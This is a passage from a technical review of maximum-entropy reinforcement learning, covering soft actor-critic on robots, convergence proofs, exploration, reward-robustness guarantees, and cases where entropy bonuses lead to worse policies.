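Squashing adds little flexibility. A Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation above about 0.71 has two peaks after the tanh, one toward each limit, but the policy cannot set their positions and widths independently. The first SAC paper described the ability to capture several near-optimal behaviors as an advantage of the maximum-entropy objective. The objective's exact optimum has this ability, but a Gaussian policy mostly loses it.

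Diffusion policies, which turn noise into an action over several steps, can represent action distributions with many peaks. But their entropy is intractable, so temperature tuning needs a substitute for it. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses a lower bound on the entropy.

### The first results

Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with several algorithms on simulated robots, training each algorithm five times. SAC did about as well as the others on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones. DDPG, an earlier method that also reuses old data but learns a deterministic policy, made no progress on Ant or either humanoid. SAC learned much faster than proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discards its data after each round of updates. On one humanoid, the results of a deterministic variant of SAC without the entropy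 terms varied far more from run to run. For the final tests, SAC used the mean action instead of a random sample, which usually earned more reward.

The second paper added experiments on physical robots. Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours, without simulation. It then handled a slope, wooden blocks and steps that it had not encountered in training. A three-fingered hand learned in 20 hours to turn a valve using camera images. Given the valve's position directly, it learned in 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours in earlier work with PPO.

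### SAC on robots in 2025 and 2026

SAC remains one of the most widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms, but PPO became the standard for legged robots. Simulators can now run thousands of copies of a robot at once, which makes PPO's need for fresh data much less of a problem. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, examined why SAC did worse in this setting and found three main causes:

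- Many simulators declare action limits far wider than the robot needs. The squashed Gaussian spreads over the whole range, so early exploration is erratic. They took the limits from the robot's joints and started with a standard deviation of 0.15.
- Simulators cut episodes off after a fixed time. Treating this like a fall makes the critics ignore all later reward, so they kept the value of the state where the episode stopped.
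- Rewards took too long to affect earlier Q-values on rough ground. They used targets that add up five steps of reward before relying on a critic.

With these changes, SAC matched PPO on five quadruped robots and surpassed it on two humanoids, using reward functions that others had designed for PPO. SAC still took more wall-clock time to train, and its results varied more between runs. Sabatini and colleagues also note that entropy-driven exploration does not help on every task.

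Seo and colleagues found the opposite on speed. Their version, FastSAC, took 15 minutes on a single graphics card to train humanoids to walk over rough ground while being pushed, much faster than PPO. They also ran policies for dancing and lifting boxes on a real robot. They used simpler rewards and a critic that predicts a distribution of returns, so the two results against PPO are not directly comparable. In their tests, averaging the two critics worked better than taking the minimum. FastTD3, a similar method with a deterministic policy and added noise, came close to FastSAC on several tasks, so the entropy term explains only part of the speed.

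*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse et al., 2026) tested six alternative critics in about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks, with randomly drawn settings. Multi-step targets computed on stored sequences gave the clearest gain, especially for continuous control. These targets are biased in principle, because older policies chose the actions in the sequences, but they helped even without a correction.

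### What recent analyses prove

Theorists have proved convergence for simplified relatives of SAC. For finite problems, Labbi and colleagues show that an entropy-regularized actor-critic needs roughly 1/ε samples to get within ε of the optimal soft value if it updates the critic enough times between policy updates, whereas SAC normally updates it once. *Convergence of an actor-critic gradient flow for entropy regularised MDPs* (Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch, 2025) covers continuous actions, with a linear critic that can represent the true Q-values.

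Zorba and Valko (2026), in *An Analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic*, come closer to the real algorithm. Their policy is a squashed Gaussian that takes one gradient step per round, but its standard deviation is fixed, its mean is linear in given features, and the critic's error has a known bound. They also use a slower-moving target,

new target ∝ (old target)^(1 − αλ) × exp(λQ),

which equals SAC's usual target when αλ = 1. With a small enough λ, the gap between the best policy found in N rounds and the optimum shrinks like N^(−1/5), apart from errors due to the critic and the Gaussian shape. Halving this part of the bound takes 32 times as many rounds. For the usual target, their bound on how far the policy lags behind contains a term that never vanishes. This does not prove that SAC fails to converge, only that their argument cannot show that it does.

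The result also requires the temperature to be high relative to the curvature of the Q-function. With one action dimension, the condition is that |d/da[(1 − a²) Q′(a)]| stays below 2α. This guarantees that the target has a single peak before squashing, so it rules out cases like the robot with two ways around an obstacle. The condition is demanding even when the Q-function has one peak. If Q(a) = −ka², it requires α > 2k, and the target then gives the worst action at least 60% of the density of the best. The usual target entropy of −1 corresponds here to a temperature of about 0.016k, less than a hundredth of what the guarantee requires.

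## What the regularizers do for optimization, exploration and robustness

Researchers give three main reasons for adding an entropy or KL term: it makes a good policy easier to reach, keeps the agent exploring, and makes the policy more robust to changes in the reward. All three have some support, but the strongest proofs concern the regularized objective rather than the reward alone.

### Premature convergence

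A policy trained by gradient ascent can settle on a mediocre action before it has learned enough about the others, and it can learn less about them as it tries them less often. Williams and Peng proposed an entropy term in 1991 to stop policies from becoming deterministic too early. A similar loss of entropy now affects the training of language models.

Policy optimization can get stuck at a suboptimal policy even without sampling noise. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) ran gradient ascent with exact gradients in a 5×5 grid that had the best reward in one corner and a smaller reward in another. About 25% of random starting policies ended up at the smaller reward. Adding an entropy bonus and gradually removing it during training reduced that share to zero.

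To see why, they made small random changes to the parameters of a policy stuck at the smaller reward. The gradient there was almost zero, and none of the changes raised the expected reward. With the entropy bonus, many of the same changes raised the objective.

Ahmed and colleagues found that the effect of policy noise on simulated robots depended on the task. They set the standard deviation of a Gaussian policy directly instead of adding an entropy bonus, and tested the final policies without noise. On the Hopper and Walker robots, the noisier policies learned faster and earned 2 to 8 times as much reward as policies with a standard deviation of 0.1. A standard deviation of 1 also allowed a learning rate 10 times larger. On HalfCheetah, final reward was similar at every noise level.

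Eysenbach and Levine (2019) object in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that optimizing a smoother objective may not solve the original problem. Removing the entropy bonus before training ends, as in the grid, partly answers this. The objection still applies if the bonus is permanent, and on some control tasks the bonus leads to a worse policy.

### Faster convergence, but to a different optimum

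Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, turned the optimization benefit into a theorem. They studied policies with a separate parameter for every state and action, whose softmax gives the probabilities. In a one-step problem, the gradient for action a is

π(a) (r(a) − E_π[r]),

so an action with a tiny probability also has a tiny gradient, however good it is. In one of their examples, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, gradient ascent is close to the optimum after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities trade places, it first moves toward the second action and needs more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

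Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients and no entropy term, the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps and cannot shrink faster. With an entropy bonus, the shortfall in the regularized objective shrinks exponentially. Both guarantees require that the agent could start in any state. Ahmed and colleagues' grid does not meet this condition, because the agent always started in the same corner.

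These two rates measure the distance to different optima. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, and let p be the probability of the better one and x = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. Under continuous gradient ascent, x increases at the rate

2p(1 − p)(1 − αx).

Without entropy (α = 0), x grows without bound and the shortfall 1 − p approaches 1/(2t). With entropy, x converges to 1/α. Near that point the remaining distance shrinks exponentially at the rate 2αp(1 − p), which is slow at low temperature because α and p(1 − p) are both close to zero. The table compares the time regularized ascent takes to cut its distance from its optimum by a factor of e with the time plain ascent takes, starting from even odds, to earn the same reward as that optimum.

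| Temperature α | Reward at the regularized optimum | Time to get e times closer to it | Time for plain ascent to earn that reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 9.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 376 | 79 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 110,000 | 11,000 |

Exponential convergence is therefore no advantage if the goal is plain reward. Entropy is more useful after a bad start, when the policy might otherwise commit to the wrong action. Mei and colleagues suggest using the bonus until the best action is the most likely one and then turning it off, but their bound on the length of the first stage grows like e^(1/α). They also tried lowering the temperature in proportion to 1/log t, but could prove only partial results.

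Natural policy gradient methods avoid part of this slowdown by correcting for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. In the two-action problem, the correction removes the factor p(1 − p), so x approaches 1/α at a rate proportional to α. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) proved that, with exact policy evaluation, convergence in the multi-step problem is exponential, and even faster (quadratic) near the optimum. But in the two-action problem, the natural gradient converges exponentially even without entropy, because x then grows at a constant speed.

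Later work extended these results beyond separate parameters for each state and action. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proved exponential convergence up to an error that depends on how well the features fit. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) covered continuous states and actions, assuming that the features can represent the soft Q-values up to a constant in each state. Both results are again for the regularized objective.

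The constants in such proofs can be extreme. Labbi and colleagues keep every action's probability above a floor that depends on the temperature, and the convergence rate they prove depends on that floor. With four actions, ten equally likely starting states, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the floor is about e^(−170,000). This is a worst-case figure, and their algorithm learned far faster in experiments, so the theorem cannot be used to predict training time.

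### Logarithmic regret under a KL penalty

The convergence results mostly assume exact gradients. An agent that learns from samples also makes mistakes as it learns, and its regret is the total shortfall over T rounds compared with using the best policy throughout. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proved that regret can grow as slowly as log T when the objective includes a KL penalty, whereas standard guarantees without the penalty grow like √T.

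The difference comes from how errors in the estimated reward affect the policy. In the one-step problem, a policy falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from the target. If the estimated rewards are wrong by a small amount e, the policy's log-odds are wrong by about e/β. KL divergence is roughly quadratic in that error, so the shortfall is on the order of e²/β. Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√t, so the shortfall in round t is about 1/(βt), and the total over T rounds is about (log T)/β.

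Without the penalty, an error of e can make the agent choose the wrong action and lose as much as e. Over a million rounds, the sum of 1/√t is about 2,000, compared with about 14 for 1/t.

Regularized regret is also measured against a different policy, the regularized optimum. In the earlier problem with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, that policy earns 0.973 per round on average. An agent that used it from the start would have no regularized regret, but over a million rounds it would earn about 27,000 less than an agent that always took the first action.

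Lowering β reduces this loss but raises the bound on regularized regret, which is proportional to 1/β. If a* is the best action, the regret in plain reward is at most

Tβ log(1/ref(a*)) + C (log T)/β,

where C does not depend on T or β. The β that minimizes this sum gives a bound proportional to √(T log T), no better than the usual rate. The KL penalty thus makes its own objective easier to learn, but this argument gives no speedup for the original one.

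This algorithm also explores through a separate bonus, not through the penalty. Zhao and colleagues add the bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain actions, then compute the regularized policy for the increased rewards. They extend the result to problems with many steps, where it gains an additional factor that grows with the square of the number of steps.

### Random choices are a poor way to search

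An entropy bonus keeps every action possible, so in a finite problem the agent will eventually try every sequence of actions, but this can take a very long time. If an agent must make 20 correct binary choices in a row to earn any reward, uniformly random play succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). With 30 choices, it succeeds about once in a billion.

A small penalty for moving in the right direction makes the reward harder to find. Suppose each correct choice carries a penalty of 0.01 and the temperature α is 0.1. Before the agent has found the reward, it learns only about the penalty, so it makes the correct choice with probability 0.475, and 20 correct choices in a row happen about once in 2.9 million attempts. Lowering the temperature makes success even rarer.

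In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu tested soft Q-learning on an exploration problem called DeepSea. The agent starts at the top left of an N×N grid and falls one row per step while moving left or right. Only the bottom right corner gives a reward, and each move to the right incurs a small penalty. Soft Q-learning scaled poorly as the grid grew, with either a table of values or neural networks. Methods that track what the agent does not yet know scaled much better.

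The entropy bonus cannot direct exploration toward unfamiliar states because it depends only on the current policy. An agent gets the same bonus for acting randomly in a state it has visited a million times as in one it has never seen.

A random policy is optimal for some search problems. Eysenbach and Levine consider an agent that must repeatedly guess where a target is hidden, without adapting to its failures. If the target is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and the right jar with probability 0.2, an agent that always looks left may never find it. The best fixed policy looks in each jar with probability proportional to the square root of the target's probability of being there, or about 2/3 and 1/3, and takes 1.8 guesses on average. Entropy-regularized learning finds this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of that jar's probability and the temperature is 1. But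 an agent that remembers its last guess can look left and then right, which takes only 1.2 guesses on average.

### Accounting for what the agent does not know

O'Donoghue and colleagues trace the exploration problem to control as inference, which uses the exponential of an estimated reward in place of the probability that an action is optimal. This substitute ignores how uncertain the estimate is, which a true posterior, conditioned on everything the agent has observed, would take into account.

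A problem with a single unknown action illustrates the difference. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 2 gives either 2 or −2 every time, with equal prior probability, and all the other actions give slightly less than 1. If there are many rounds, the agent should try action 2 once, because it then knows which action is best for the remaining rounds. At worst, that trial yields 3 less than action 1 would have.

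An agent that exponentiates expected rewards values action 2 at 0, the average of 2 and −2. With 11 actions and a temperature of α = 0.1, it tries action 2 about once in 220,000 rounds. A higher temperature makes it try action 2 more often, but it then also keeps taking inferior actions after it has learned which action is best.

Their repair, K-learning, averages the exponential over the agent's uncertainty instead of exponentiating the average. Action 2 is then worth

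α log(½e^(2/α) + ½e^(−2/α)),

which is about 1.93 at α = 0.1. The table gives the chance of trying action 2 in the first round, with the small differences between the other actions ignored.

| Temperature α | Exponential of the expected reward | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000045 | 0.999 |

The same log-average-exponential caused excessive gambling when the agent applied it to a coin toss, whose outcome stays uncertain however often the agent tosses the coin. K-learning applies the formula to uncertainty about an action's average value, which the agent can reduce by trying the action. One trial of action 2 removes this uncertainty and therefore the optimism.

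In problems with many steps, K-learning approximates this value by adding a bonus of

σ²/(2α n(s, a))

to the estimated reward, where n(s, a) is how often the agent has taken action a in state s and σ is a constant. The algorithm then solves the soft Bellman equation with the increased rewards and follows a schedule for the temperature. The bonus for a rarely visited state raises the values of earlier states that lead to it, so the agent will plan a long route to reach it. K-learning's regret bound matches the best known bound for Thompson sampling, which picks actions according to their posterior probability of being best, up to logarithmic factors.

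Visit counts help little when an agent almost never sees the same state twice. In their neural-network experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among 20 networks. They left open how well this would scale to large problems, and acknowledged that ordinary entropy-regularized methods can perform extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty.

### An adversary who changes the rewards

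The robustness claim also has an exact form. Suppose an adversary sees the agent's policy and then replaces each reward r(a) with r(a) − Δ(a), choosing Δ to make the agent's expected reward as low as possible. In a one-step problem with a KL penalty, the adversary may use any Δ that satisfies

Σ_a ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1.

Brekelmans and colleagues show that the lowest expected reward the adversary can cause is E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ ref). The policy that maximizes the regularized objective therefore has the highest guaranteed reward in this game.

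The proof follows from the non-negativity of KL divergence. Let w(a) = ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/β), so that the constraint says that w sums to at most 1. The adversary's average reduction is then

E_π[Δ] = β KL(π ‖ ref) − β E_π[log(π/w)].

The last average is never negative, and it is zero when w = π. The adversary's best choice is therefore Δ(a) = β log[π(a)/ref(a)], which lowers the rewards of actions that the agent takes more often than the reference does and raises the rewards of actions it takes less often.

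With two actions whose rewards are 2 and 1, a uniform reference and β = 1, the regularized optimum chooses the first action with probability 0.731. The adversary lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, so both become 1.62 and the agent can't earn more by favoring either action.

| Policy | Expected reward without the adversary | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 2.00 | 1.31 |
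| Regularized optimum | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Uniform | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Eysenbach and Levine proved a similar result for the entropy bonus at a temperature of 1. Their adversary can change the rewards to r(s, a) − log q(a | s) for any policy q. Since log q is never positive, the adversary can only raise rewards or leave them unchanged. In the two-action problem, its worst choice raises both rewards to 2.31. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that people don't usually want robustness to higher rewards. The KL version with a uniform reference subtracts log 2 from both modified rewards, which gives 1.62 again. The two versions select the same policy, but only the KL version protects against any reductions in reward.

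### Which changes the guarantee covers

Many real disturbances would violate the constraint on Δ. The adversary can never lower the average reward under the reference policy. It can lower the reward of an action a by at most β log(1/ref(a)), and only if it raises another action's reward in the same state. In the two-action problem, reducing the first reward by 0.5 and leaving the second unchanged breaks the constraint, since ½e^0.5 + ½ ≈ 1.32, which exceeds 1. Reducing both rewards by any amount also breaks it.

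When rewards change in ways outside the permitted set, randomizing may help or hurt. If the first reward falls from 2 to 0.5, the regularized policy earns 0.63, compared with 0.50 for always taking the first action. If the second reward falls from 1 to −3, the regularized policy earns 0.66, compared with 2 for always taking the first action. In both cases the regularized policy earns far less than 1.62.

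Increasing β allows the adversary larger changes but lowers the guaranteed reward. A designer who expects a particular kind of reward error would therefore have to check whether the allowed changes include it and whether the guarantee is still high enough to be useful. Eysenbach and Levine tested their theorem on ten random problems with five actions each, using the worst rewards from the set the theorem covers. The regularized policy achieved the best possible guarantee, as the theorem predicts, but they did not test disturbances from outside that set.

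The theorem also assumes that the environment's transitions stay the same, so it does not explain why the walking robot Minitaur, trained only on flat ground, could handle slopes and steps. This terrain changed how the robot's actions affected its movement but did not change which movements earned a reward.

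## When the entropy bonus selects a worse policy

An entropy bonus can make a good policy easier to find, but it also changes which policy is optimal. With finitely many actions, the temperature limits how much reward the agent can lose from this change. With continuous actions there is no such general limit, and on a task that needs precise control the regularized optimum may usually fail. The optimum also depends on how the designer specifies the task, including the number of actions and when an episode ends.

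### A sure loss against a precise win

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with two decisions. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number to a bad one. In the good state the agent picks again, earning +1 for a number between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the range, and −20 for anything else. In the bad state every action earns −1. The best policy picks a negative number and then a number near zero, for a reward of 1.

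Let α = 1 and γ = 0.99. The soft values of the two states are

good: log(0.2e¹ + 1.8e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.609,

bad: log(2e⁻¹) ≈ −0.307.

Discounting them by one step gives soft Q-values of −0.603 and −0.304 for the first decision. The two halves of the range are equally long, so the soft-optimal policy picks the losing half with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·³⁰), or about 57%. Its expected final reward is about −0.15.

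The agent avoids the good state because the entropy bonus is smaller there, not because it is likely to miss the winning interval. Once in the good state, the soft-optimal policy almost never picks a number outside that interval. A policy confined to the interval has an entropy of at most log 0.2 ≈ −1.61, while in the bad state the agent can choose uniformly and have an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69. The difference of log 10 ≈ 2.30 is larger than the difference of 2 in reward.

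Soft actor-critic (SAC) did worse than the exact optimum. Its Gaussian policy has to be much narrower than the winning interval to avoid the −20, which lowers its entropy further. From SAC's learned policies, Zhang and colleagues estimate the two Q-values at −1.70 and −0.49. (Computing the entropies exactly from the means and standard deviations they report gives about −1.19 and −0.31, in the same order.) SAC's mean action settled near the middle of the losing half, and almost all its trajectories ended with −1. PPO without an entropy bonus learned to choose the winning half.

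### Adding a trap to any problem

Zhang and colleagues generalize the example into a construction that they call an entropic bifurcation extension. They choose a state s in an existing problem and insert a new state before each state that can follow it. In the new state, actions in one interval, A₁, lead on to the original next state, and actions in another interval, A₂, end the episode with some final reward. If continuing is worth Q₁ and ending is worth Q₂, the soft value of the new state is

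α log(|A₁| exp(Q₁/α) + |A₂| exp(Q₂/α)),

where |A₁| and |A₂| are the lengths of the intervals. By choosing the lengths and the final reward, the designer can give the new state any soft value. The soft-optimal policy at s depends only on the soft Q-values there, so the designer can make it match a chosen distribution. A small extra reward compensates for the delay of one step. As long as ending the episode is worth less than continuing, the best policy for ordinary reward stays the same.

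Their theorem states that the soft-optimal policy at s can be made to follow any distribution without affecting the policy in other states. Repeating the construction at every state produces a problem whose soft-optimal policy earns as little as the worst policy of the original problem. The theorem needs the qualification that different actions lead to different next states, because two actions with the same reward and the same next state always have the same soft Q-value.

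The theorem concerns the exact optimum, so more data or better exploration would not help. But the designer adapts the trap to a given temperature, and a lower temperature requires a narrower trap. The entropy bonus cancels a reward advantage of D over a state where any action will do only if the winning actions occupy less than a fraction e^(−D/α) of the action range. With D = 2 and α = 0.2, that is about 1 part in 22,000. This requirement is less strict than it sounds because it applies to all action dimensions together. A robot with eight joints meets it if each joint must stay within about 29% of its range, since 0.29⁸ is about 1 in 20,000.

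### Why the finite-action bound does not apply

With k actions, the soft optimum loses at most α log k/(1 − γ) in ordinary reward, but the proof requires that entropy is never negative. With continuous actions, entropy has no lower limit, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is minus infinity for a policy that always takes exactly the same action. Such a policy may earn the most reward and still have the lowest possible soft value, so the first step of the proof fails.

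A more general bound shows what replaces log k. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, write the objective as reward minus α times a KL divergence from a reference policy. Let π° be the best policy for ordinary reward, π* the regularized optimum, and K(π) the expected discounted sum of a policy's KL divergences along its own trajectories. Then

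R(π°) − αK(π°) ≤ R(π*) − αK(π*) ≤ R(π*),

so the loss is at most αK(π°). With k actions and a uniform reference, each divergence is at most log k, which gives the earlier bound. With continuous actions and a policy that must stay within a fraction f of the range, the divergence is log(1/f) per decision. It grows without limit as the required precision increases, and for a deterministic policy the bound is infinite.

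The loss can be finite even when the bound on it is infinite. In *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space*, Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024) proved that, for a class of continuous control problems, the error due to the KL term vanishes as the temperature goes to zero, provided the reference covers the action space well enough. This is consistent with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, because each problem has its own low enough temperature and no single temperature is low enough for all of them.

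### Vehicle, quadrotor and quadruped

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in three simulated control tasks:

- A vehicle has to follow a curved track at high speed, with tires that can slip.
- A quadrotor has to follow a path, and the agent sets the speed of each of its four rotors.
- A small four-legged robot has to walk while keeping its balance.

PPO without an entropy bonus did better than SAC with α = 0.2 on all three tasks, with five training runs each. SAC learned well in an easier version of the quadrotor task, where the agent controlled only total thrust and pitch.

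PPO and SAC differ in much more than the entropy term, so the comparison alone does not identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an additional critic on SAC's data, leaving entropy out of its targets. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, the soft Q-values were high over a broad region of actions, and SAC steered further off course. The additional critic's ordinary Q-values peaked in a small region that corresponded to braking and steering back, which is what PPO did. In the quadrotor task, SAC also failed to apply the thrust needed to stay up, although the ordinary Q-values favored a better action.

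For a more direct test, they let the algorithm switch critics during training. Their variant, SAC-AdaEnt, samples several actions in each state and compares the two critics' values for those actions. If the values differ too much, it updates the policy with the ordinary Q-values. The table gives the average return and its standard deviation for three tasks, including Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot on which SAC usually does well. Higher returns are better.

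| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatically tuned α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

Removing future entropy from the values in selected states roughly halved the quadrotor's shortfall. The vehicle also improved on average, but its results varied so much across the five runs that they are weak evidence. Automatic tuning, which applies one temperature to all states, improved the vehicle's results and worsened the quadrotor's, and it did not match PPO on any of the three hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues do not propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics properly requires knowing their values across the whole action space, which is unrealistic in high dimensions.

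The same distortion can be useful. SAC beat PPO on Hopper, on balancing a two-link arm and on getting around a wall. At the wall, the PPO agent moved toward the goal, stopped in front of the obstacle and gradually lost the randomness it needed to find a way around. On Hopper, the soft Q-values led the robot to lean forward. This looked worse than standing more stably at that stage of training, but it eventually led to faster hopping.

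A poor result from SAC also doesn't prove that entropy is at fault. Sabatini and colleagues got SAC to match PPO on quadruped robots without removing the entropy term, and they say it is an open question when entropy helps and when it hurts.

### Duplicated actions

Suppose two actions are equally good, and someone adds nine copies of one of them to the action set. The copies do not change what the agent can achieve, but the entropy-regularized optimum gives all 11 entries the same probability, so the duplicated action's total probability rises from 1/2 to 10/11. Ten copies have the same effect as raising the action's reward by α log 10, so duplication can also make a slightly worse action the most likely choice.

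Real action sets contain many near-copies, such as video game buttons that do nothing in the current state. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) proposes rewarding the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of the action. This restores the even split in the example with copies.

Later choices have a similar effect. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) considers an agent that can take a direct route or go to a state that offers n further routes. All the routes have the same reward. Without discounting, the agent takes the direct route with probability 1/(n + 1), as on the map with three routes, where n = 2. The paper proposes dividing the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions available. The agent then takes the direct route a third of the time, whatever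 n is. With a KL penalty toward the uniform policy in each state, it would do so half the time.

### Changing the units of an action

With continuous actions, the choice of action variable has an effect similar to duplicating discrete actions. Suppose an agent sets a vehicle's speed, and all speeds up to some limit are equally good. If the action is the speed, the optimal policy is uniform over speeds. If the action is the vehicle's kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of the speed, the optimal policy is uniform over energies, so the agent picks a speed in the upper half of the range three quarters of the time instead of half the time.

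In general, if b = f(a) expresses the same action in new units, the entropies are related by

H(b) = H(a) + E[log |f′(a)|].

Measuring entropy in the new units is therefore equivalent to adding α log |f′(a)| to the reward for a. If f is linear, this term is a constant and does not affect the choice between actions in a state, though it can still affect the optimal episode length. If f is nonlinear, the optimum changes.

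Many implementations of PPO sample from a Gaussian and then squash or clip the result, but compute the entropy before that step. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou et al., 2026) tested the effect on a simulated walking leg with 80 muscles, using tanh to squash the actions. When the entropy bonus was computed before squashing, 71% of muscle commands were within 5% of a limit, compared with 30% without a bonus and 19% when the bonus was computed after squashing.

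The Gaussian's entropy before squashing depends only on its width, so a bonus on that entropy always favors a wider distribution, even when most samples already land near the limits. A bonus on the entropy after squashing also moves the mean toward the middle, because a distribution crowded against a limit has low entropy. Commands near the middle are not necessarily better for the task, and He and colleagues obtained similar means by penalizing the means directly.

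The declared limits of the action range matter for the same reason as the units. In *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, Raffin (2025) investigated why SAC learned nothing on a simulated quadruped task that PPO solved in minutes. The simulator allowed actions from −100 to 100, which could command a joint rotation of more than 1,400 degrees, while the trained PPO policy used less than 5% of that range. SAC spreads its initial actions over the full range, so the robot thrashed about. SAC solved the task after Raffin narrowed the limits, changed the network and lowered the initial temperature, so the temperature was only part of the problem.

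### A reward for staying alive

An agent collects the entropy bonus at every step until the episode ends. With ten actions and α = 0.1, choosing uniformly at random earns a bonus of 0.1 × log 10 ≈ 0.23 per step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted bonuses from doing so forever add up to as much as 0.23/0.01 ≈ 23, more than a reward of 10 for reaching a goal that ends the episode.

Suppose one of the ten actions reaches the goal and the other nine leave the agent where it is. Choosing randomly among those nine forever is worth about 22, so the soft-optimal agent almost never goes to the goal. With a KL penalty toward the uniform policy and the same coefficient, it goes to the goal with probability about 0.66 at each step. The KL term is never positive, so the agent cannot gain by prolonging the episode to act randomly.

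The switch to a worse policy can be abrupt. In a grid experiment by Mohammadpour and colleagues, an agent with 2n actions moves through an n-dimensional grid and receives −1 per step until it reaches the far corner. With α = 0.4, the time to reach the corner became very large for n above 6. The maximum entropy bonus per step is 0.4 log 12 ≈ 0.99 in six dimensions and 0.4 log 14 ≈ 1.06 in seven, so from seven dimensions on, the bonus for moving uniformly at random exceeds the step penalty.

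*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls this effect reward inflation and demonstrates it on a chain of five positions. The reward is −0.05 per step until the agent reaches the last position. Actions range from −1 to 1, so at α = 0.2 a uniform policy collects an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, which makes the net reward about 0.09. SAC with α fixed at this value hardly ever reached the end. When α was tuned automatically, SAC eventually succeeded every time, but it needed more data than versions without the inflated reward.

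They saw similar behavior in a simulated two-legged walker. Falling ends the episode with a penalty of 100, and moving forward earns reward. Partway through training, SAC's robot did the splits and stayed there until the time limit, collecting entropy bonuses without advancing. The tuning later lowered the temperature enough to remove the advantage of staying there, but the policy took a long time to recover.

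With continuous actions, the policy's entropy can be negative. The entropy term then subtracts from the agent's return at each additional step, which makes ending the episode early more attractive. For a robot with six motors and α = 0.05, a policy at SAC's usual target entropy of −6 loses 0.3 per step, or 30 in discounted total if the episode never ends. If entropy starts positive and becomes negative during training, the bonus rewards survival at first and penalizes it later.

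### Which remedies address which failure

Lowering the temperature counteracts all of these effects, because they depend on the size of the bonus relative to the reward. For finite problems, Müller and Cayci proved that the loss shrinks roughly like e^(−Δ/α), where Δ depends on the problem. Once the temperature is low enough, this is much faster than the linear bound suggests. The table gives the probability of choosing the losing half in the example with two decisions. The last column shows the effect of a different change, applying the bonus only to the current update.

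| Temperature α | Future entropy included in the value | Bonus on the current update only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 27% |
| 1 | 57% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.005% |

The preference reverses at α = 2/log 10 ≈ 0.87. However, starting with a low temperature loses much of the exploration the bonus was meant to provide. A temperature of 0.2 is well below the threshold in this example, but the vehicle and quadrotor results show that it can be too high elsewhere.

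Starting with a high temperature and reducing it is a compromise. Sethi and colleagues analyzed an idealized algorithm that follows exact gradients continuously. With finitely many actions, a temperature that falls like 1/s, where s is training time, gives an error in ordinary reward of order 1/s. With continuous actions, they proved that a temperature that falls like 1/√s gives an error of order 1/√s, up to a logarithmic factor. These guarantees do not cover a neural network that learns from its own samples. Yu and colleagues warn that by the time the temperature is low, the policy may be stuck in a poor solution with too little randomness to escape.

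Scaling up all rewards by a constant is equivalent to lowering the temperature, so it isn't a separate remedy. Changing some rewards relative to others can help with a specific failure. In the example with ten actions, raising the goal reward from 10 to 30 or subtracting 0.23 from the reward at each step would make the goal worth reaching. The designer would have to redo the calculation whenever the temperature or the number of actions changed, and automatic tuning changes the temperature throughout training.

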